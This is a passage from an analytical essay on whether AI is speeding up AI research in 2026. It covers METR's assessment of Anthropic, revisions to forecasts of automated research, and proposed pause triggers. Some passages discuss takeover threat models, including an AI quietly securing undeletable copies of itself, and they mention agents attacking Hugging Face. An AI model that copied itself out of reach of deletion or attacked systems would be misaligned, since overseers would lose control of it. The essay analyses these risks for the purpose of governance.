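METR's finding about computing power doesn't refute this objection, because a company can change its training method without increasing its total computing any faster than before. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits the objection, though it has other explanations. METR's staff saw far more than the public index and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which counts against the objection. Outsiders have to decide how much to trust that judgment without seeing the evidence behind it.

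### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The number 2 matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the July 2026 version, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
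2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was writing a large majority of the code the company merged. It judged that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic had less confidence in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

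METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

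In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration. A few days before Cotra's article, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

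Part of the disagreement may come from two different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with past progress. By METR's figures, progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. Progress could therefore be almost twice as fast as it used to be but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's sentence might have been literally true, but the policy's first condition uses the historical comparison, and a reader would hardly guess from "not yet" that the private estimate was so close to two.

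The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than anyone can measure. METR's interval for the main analysis runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a year of excellent data could leave a company unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold. The company needs a rule for what to do while it is unsure, or it can wait for better evidence until the acceleration is well past the limit.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speedup

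Cotra uses a four-step calculation to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the parts that Anthropic removed.

1. *From capability to software.* The capability of a model depends on "effective compute", the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If training computing grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. For total growth to go from 1 to 2, software's contribution must go from 0.5 to 1.5, which is three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

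2. *From software to labor.* Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and AI gives them no more computers. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to labor<sup>½</sup> × experiments<sup>½</sup>. To make it two or three times as fast with no additional experiments, the speedup of labor has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9.

3. *From the start of the acceleration to now.* Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Growth in staff and computing used to make up for this, but only enough to sustain the old pace. To sustain a doubled pace for several months, the speedup from AI has to keep growing. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for the present to about 10.

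4. *A comparison with staff reports.* Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in this sense to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. Replacing one researcher with ten would speed up the work less, because ten people duplicate one another's work and have to hold meetings. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched the speedup by hiring any number of people. Computers outside the bubble still run at their usual speed, so an experiment that takes a week would feel like ten weeks to the researchers waiting for it.

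The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies her first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software previously supplied half of the growth and that AI caused 80% of the increase in pace.

| Pace of progress | Source of the figure | Software progress due to AI | Speedup of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2 | 1.3 |
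| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 3.9 | 15 |

Squaring the pace of software progress turns moderate uncertainty about that pace into large uncertainty about the required speedup of researchers. The assumption that labor and experiments have equal weight matters just as much. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, the required speedup is about 6 with equal weights, but about 4 if labor has two thirds of the weight and about 16 if it has one third. Cotra acknowledges that the speedup could plausibly be substantially more or less than 10.

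The agreement with the employees' figure of 12 is only weak support, because people have judged their own speedup badly before. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling and works out how much it must have sped up researchers. If reasoning training caused the doubling instead, as nostalgebraist suspects, the researchers need not have sped up at all, so the calculated tenfold speedup can't be evidence that AI was the cause. The calculation can still be used to test the claims behind it. If a reliable measurement showed that Anthropic's researchers were only twice as productive, then either the pace hadn't doubled or AI wasn't responsible for a large share of the doubling.

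### What insiders and outsiders can see

People inside an AI company can see its unreleased models, the computing power used for each training run, the failed experiments that rarely become public, and which ideas came from people and which from AI. Separating the causes of an acceleration would require this information. But insiders know only their own company well, have a financial interest in how the public sees it, and may badly misjudge the speed of progress.

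Outsiders can compare companies. Nostalgebraist's objection used only public scores, but it depends on a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic that someone looking at only one of them would have missed. Outsiders can also track how much people use and pay for AI. Naam checked forecasts against practice using the task lengths that OpenAI and Google published from their internal work, and nobody could have done this from benchmarks.

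Combined revenue can grow faster even when no single company's growth speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

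For example, if one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined rate eventually levels off near tenfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at roughly its old rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue, which would be a real acceleration for the industry.

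### A burst or a compounding rise

An acceleration of any size can be a temporary burst, a permanent shift to a faster steady rate, or the start of a rise that feeds on itself. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He thought METR's findings were strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Others, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, were less cautious.

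Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI adds to research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in labor. He has changed his mind less about the second stage. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing rules out the view that computing already limits everything, but computing might still become the limit later. He thinks the third stage is slightly stronger than he did before, because part of the recent progress came from AI being easier to improve than he had expected.

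He points out that something caused the acceleration, so if AI added little labor, ordinary research must have produced more progress than expected. Someone who is skeptical about the first stage should therefore become more optimistic about the third. This doesn't apply to someone who doubts that progress sped up at all, and that doubt could still be right, since alternative analyses go as low as 1.1.

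The most informative thing to watch is probably whether the speedup AI gives researchers keeps growing. If it reached tenfold and stayed there, progress would be fast for a while and then slow down as ideas got harder to find, by the reasoning in Cotra's third step. A large speedup may therefore produce only a temporary burst. For progress to compound, each improvement in AI has to bring a large enough further speedup with staff and computing held constant.

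The available figures allow a rough check of whether the loop is self-sustaining. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup in April, and its staff reported about twelvefold by early November. According to dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index was rising by 29 points a year, or about 17 points in seven months. The reported speedup therefore tripled over about 17 points, which is between 6% and 7% per point. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a self-sustaining loop requires about 15% per point, or about 7% if software efficiency is improving as fast as the highest estimate they cite. On these figures the loop is strong but probably still below the threshold. The check relies on self-reports, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's. But a company that measured its researchers' speedup properly every few months could do the same calculation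 with much better data.

The slope of the index is easier to observe, but using it to distinguish the two explanations takes longer. The points should settle on a new straight line after a change in training methods, but keep curving upward if the rise is compounding. After a year of data, METR's interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. An increase from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old pace over the following year would still fall within that interval, and by then the rise might have gone a long way.

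Comparing companies could help sooner. OpenAI has already had its doubling from reasoning models, and its researchers use AI agents heavily. If agents were behind Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's index should accelerate a second time, with some delay if its models are less useful for research. If OpenAI's index stays on its current trend while Anthropic's settles at about the same slope, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely.

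AI's progress on work that computers can't grade might be another sign of acceleration. Most of the measured acceleration is on well-specified tasks, and people still make most of the decisions about what to work on. As long as METR's researchers find none of the evaluations that AI designs worth using, the loop depends on human judgment at one of its slowest points. If they started to prefer the models' designs to their own, that dependence would be weakening, and they could notice this even if every benchmark had reached 100% months before.

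## How the choice of terms shapes forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to revise their predictions within two weeks. Forecasts published by the end of November 2026 included AI probably taking over AI research in 2027, one researcher's median date of 2040 for full automation, and a risk of about 10% of an AI takeover within a year. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different events.

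The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, provides a useful record of how much a forecast depends on the event chosen. It published forecasts in February, April, August and November 2026, naming the milestones and explaining each change.

### Three milestones

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would give up its human software engineers before it gave up AI. The definition compares how well AI and engineers would each do without the other. They might still do better together, so a company could pass this milestone and keep all its engineers, and outsiders couldn't date it by watching for layoffs.

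The test for a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is similar but compares the AI with stronger human researchers. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with a SAR would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the best researchers in the world and no AI.

The third milestone, a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* or TED-AI, covers far more than AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike a SAR, a TED-AI could not be bad at legal work. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, because a SAR could do the necessary research itself. Timelines concern when each milestone arrives, while the time between the two is one measure of takeoff speed.

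### From a milestone to a date

Nobody can directly measure what a company would rather do, so the project extrapolates a proxy. It first used METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, but nobody knows how long that horizon must be for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. By August the project preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

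The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the subtraction leaves AI's contribution.) If U is the present uplift, V the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and D the doubling time, then the wait is

D × log<sub>2</sub>((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's more aggressive forecasts, had median estimates of 2 for U, 20 for V and five months for D. With those estimates, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of the table shows his result, and the other rows change one number at a time.

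| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift required | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |

The required uplift of 32 is the median in the project's full model. The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, and so does the 3.5-month doubling time, after a correction. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward.

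Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, while disagreement about the present uplift shifts it by nearly twenty months. Once forecasters agree on a milestone, its exact threshold matters less than how much AI helps programmers today, and people have judged that poorly.

The project compared several methods for the SAR in November. One extrapolates "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

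| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste, on a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift, on an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

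The results span about sixteen months, although every row concerns the same milestone. Unlike most of the simple methods, the full model includes the further speedup that automation would bring. Including this speedup also lets the project forecast beyond the SAR to a TED-AI.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, someone might give 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spread the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an even chance that the event comes after 2029.

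According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The other members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. The article suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress on the measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, takeoff began 21 months after the scenario was published and ended after 33. Dividing by 0.65 stretches these to 32 and 51 months, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

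Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time had a later start and a faster takeoff. He expected full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year after that, so both forecasts had superintelligence arriving in roughly 2030. Eli Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

The 65% figure also depended on which measures went into it. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the project estimated that the uplift from AI in software research was only 17% of what it had predicted. The blog Second Thoughts pointed this out and argued that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The 17% was surely more relevant to a reader interested in self-improvement, though much of the shortfall came from the project lowering its estimate of how much AI had initially helped.

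Later in the year the dates moved earlier. The table gives medians for one milestone, the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Time left | Lifland's median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | 47 months | Early 2032 | 73 months |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 27 months | Mid-2030 | 51 months |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | 15 months | January 2030 | 41 months |

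In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change partly to new data. METR had revised its time horizons, and new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

But Kokotajlo had also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had previously thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so on a simple exponential this decision accounts for about a third of the shift in his date. The decision may well have been a good one, but it changed what the milestone requires without changing its name.

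The August forecasts moved the expected arrival of the Automated Coder, and with it the start of takeoff, somewhat earlier again. But in the same update, Lifland and colleagues changed their model so that a software improvement helps only after a company has trained a new system with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely and the modeled takeoff, if anything, slower.

The November update came five days after METR's assessment and contained the largest revision. All its authors now thought that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved earlier by about a year or more in under three months. Lifland's median moved further, since he had expected even the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, only in January 2030.

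Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and his November forecast for the SAR was also 2027. Someone who treated both as forecasts of "automated AI research" would wrongly conclude that he hadn't changed his mind.

### The forecast that got under 4%

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI had been progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. That put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on the kind of measure where it had seemed furthest behind in February. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the project's models, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

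A measured result this unlikely under a model can mean that something unlikely happened, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is wrong. The February 2027 forecast in the earlier table assumes the first explanation, because it comes from discarding every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. Fewer than forty in a thousand of Kokotajlo's simulations would reach 1.7, so the date depends on a small and unusual group.

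METR, however, would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. To use invented numbers, if METR would report roughly what it did in 80% of cases where the true speedup from AI is at least 1.7, and in 10% of cases where it is smaller, then someone who gave a speedup of at least 1.7 a 4% chance should raise that to 25%. The project has some reason to go higher, because such a large surprise also suggests that the original 4% was overconfident. The authors looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecasts sensibly draw on the simpler methods too, though most of those also rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it.

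Mowshowitz put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thought the November revisions went in the right direction, though he worried that some people were overreacting. Many of the revisions seemed overdue to him, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

### Whether the predicted explosion recedes

If the explosion were a mirage of the kind Kelly described, the time left until the forecast date would stay about the same however long people waited. That is roughly what happened from the summer of 2024 to April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 and so stayed about three years away. By the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The explosion comes after that milestone in the project's model, so its median must have been at least as late. A skeptic in January 2026 could fairly have said that the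 forecast date was being pushed back faster than time was passing.

Over the next 7.5 months, the forecasts moved earlier instead. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predicted dates for the Automated Coder each came about 32 months closer, compared with 7.5 months if the predictions had not changed.

Neither period is strong evidence about the explosion itself. Forecasters who use their evidence well can't know in advance which way they will next revise, because if they knew, they would revise at once. So it is normal for dates to move in both directions, and the authors titled their April update with a reminder that they had promised this. Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates are not very suspicious either, because if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

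The record rules out one version of Kelly's argument, in which forecasters always put the jump at the same distance in the future, but it can't show that the jump will come. The November forecast can be tested at the end of 2027. If companies have continued at full speed and there is no SAR by then, the forecasters will have been wrong about an event they considered likely.

### "Slow" does not mean "late"

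Christiano, who gave slow takeoff its best-known definition in 2018, was among those who sounded most alarmed in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

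Dividing the 10% by a third to get a 30% chance that superintelligence leads to a takeover isn't valid, because the third assumes that development continues without a slowdown, while the 10% allows for the chance that it doesn't. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, also reports that a week earlier, in Toronto, Christiano had called takeover a high risk within three years, a third forecast with a longer period and no stated probability. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His reasons included METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

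Christiano could still hold his old view, because a slow takeoff can also be near its end. If AI improves gradually from 2018 until it far surpasses people in 2028, the takeoff lasts ten years, but someone who first notices it in late 2026 has little more than a year left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. Christiano's main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase the amount and quality of labor going into AI research.

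By Christiano's own output test, though, the future he fears would probably be a fast takeoff, since superintelligence in 2027 would leave no time for output to double over four years first. It would count as slow only if the economic effects lagged by several years. He also saw very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth", though capability itself could still rise smoothly.

A late median can likewise hide a substantial chance of an early explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. These forecasts seem thirteen years apart, but when both considered the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil gave it a probability of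 about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Both thought that this difference was not huge, and that either probability was high enough for the world to need a plan.

### When self-improvement starts

The forecasts so far have been for things AI will be able to do. Mowshowitz lists six kinds of date that people might have in mind when they talk about timelines:

1. An AI system gains some particular capability.
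2. AI has some effect on the physical world.
3. Human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
4. AI has taken over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop.
5. AI is visibly in charge.
6. Everyone is dead.

The order of these events is uncertain. The third could precede the second, for example if an AI system secured copies of itself that nobody could delete and then waited. People who dated the takeover by its visible effects would then put it months too late.

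The fourth date has caused its own dispute, because it is unclear whether recursive self-improvement has a starting moment. Mowshowitz accepts that it is "not technically one singular moment", and links to a post about this by the journalist Kelsey Piper. He still finds it useful to talk about a point when self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress that should keep accelerating through advances that would once have taken many years.

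This is reasonable, but his description has two parts, and either could happen without the other. People might leave the loop without any lasting acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Progress might also accelerate for a long time while people still approve every important decision. A forecaster has to say which of the two would count as meeting the description.

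Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A company together with its models has been improving itself for years, but no model has yet produced its successor without help.

The policy writer Dean Ball, who also wrote about what to call recursive self-improvement in November, had argued in February that people might not notice when it started. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he observed that most people can no longer keep track of AI progress, so a bystander might not notice a change from "extremely fast" to "world historically fast". Automated research could speed up progress dramatically, and commentators would still complain that it had only led to more of the same.

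People who agree on the data can still date the start of a takeoff differently, depending on how they define it. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Someone who dates the start from the first noticeable share would choose March, someone who requires a quarter of the work would choose August, and someone who requires all of it would say takeoff has not started.

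### Capability and its effects

A forecast of what AI can do also differs from a forecast of what it will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. If AI discovers promising drugs much faster than people do, patients still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his coauthors want to know which parts of drug testing could safely go faster.

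By their reasoning, a TED-AI might arrive in 2027, and hospitals, courts and schools might still look much the same in 2030. That would prove both their forecast and the AI Futures Project's right. A headline announcing "no AI revolution yet" would be evidence about only one of the two forecasts.

Slow institutions offer less protection against some of the other events on Mowshowitz's list. An AI company can use its own models for research the day they are ready, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession. An AI system that tried to seize power wouldn't need institutions such as hospitals to adopt it first. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this problem by calling on society to invest in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defense, rather than relying on slow adoption to keep people safe.

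They also dispute one of the inputs to the SAR forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A SAR has to be good at this kind of work. If research taste improves more slowly than the project's straight-line projection, the SAR will come later than 2027, even if every benchmark stays on trend. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a series of results would be much more informative than one failure.

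### What should trigger action

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper through a program at the University of Cambridge, warning about the automation of AI research. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, quotes their central sentence: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Under some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If AI reached expert level, a single developer might then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

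The authors accept that limits on computing, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. But in one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks.

Their central sentence makes the dispute about a starting moment a practical problem. A government that waits for the explosion to begin needs a way to tell that it has begun, and by then it may be too late to act.

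One option is to wait for a jump in capability that everybody can see. Suppose a company's AI doubles in capability every two months, and the company releases each model four months after finishing it. When a release alarms the public, the company already has a system four times as capable. If legislators then need six months to pass a law, it takes effect when the company's best system is 32 times as capable as the one that alarmed the public. On Ball's account, there might be no such release.

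Some current plans depend on a visible event anyway. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and concludes that a pause or a sharp slowdown may have to come within six to twelve months. He recommends approaching the companies and the state of California now, but lobbying the federal government only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That may be a realistic view of Washington, but the federal response would then depend on a disaster of about that size happening in time.

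The alternative is to act on a measured rate, as with Anthropic's twofold threshold. Such a trigger can respond before the public sees anything, but measurement error can cause false alarms. Suppose a regulator may order a pause when progress reaches twice its old pace. The true pace is 1.6 times the old one, and each quarterly measurement has a standard error of 0.3, slightly better than METR's. A single measurement has a 9% chance of coming out above 2. Over a year of four independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is 32%.

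The regulator could require two high readings in a row, which cuts the chance of a false alarm to under 1% for any given pair. But if the true pace rises to 2.2, two successive readings will fail to trigger the pause 44% of the time, and even when they do trigger it, the pause comes three months later. Real errors would also be less independent than these figures assume, since the same flawed benchmark can skew the readings for four quarters in a row.

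No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed warnings, so it makes sense to respond to weak evidence with mild measures and keep disruptive ones for strong evidence. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an inspection, but a great deal if it halts an industry. The proposals in the September paper fit this approach fairly well. The paper calls for governments to see how far companies have automated their research, require incident reports and use independent evaluators. It also calls for ways to pause or slow the work to be in place before anyone needs them.

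Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. The pause would end when a company met a security standard, so the proposal doesn't depend on detecting a takeoff. Inspectors can check locks and access controls more easily than they can tell when an intelligence explosion began. He admits that few people share his view.

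In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He is responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

A pause would also make the project's forecasts much harder to check, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows down. If governments stopped the work in early 2027 and no SAR had appeared by 2028, critics could call the forecast a false alarm, while its authors could say the pause was the reason.
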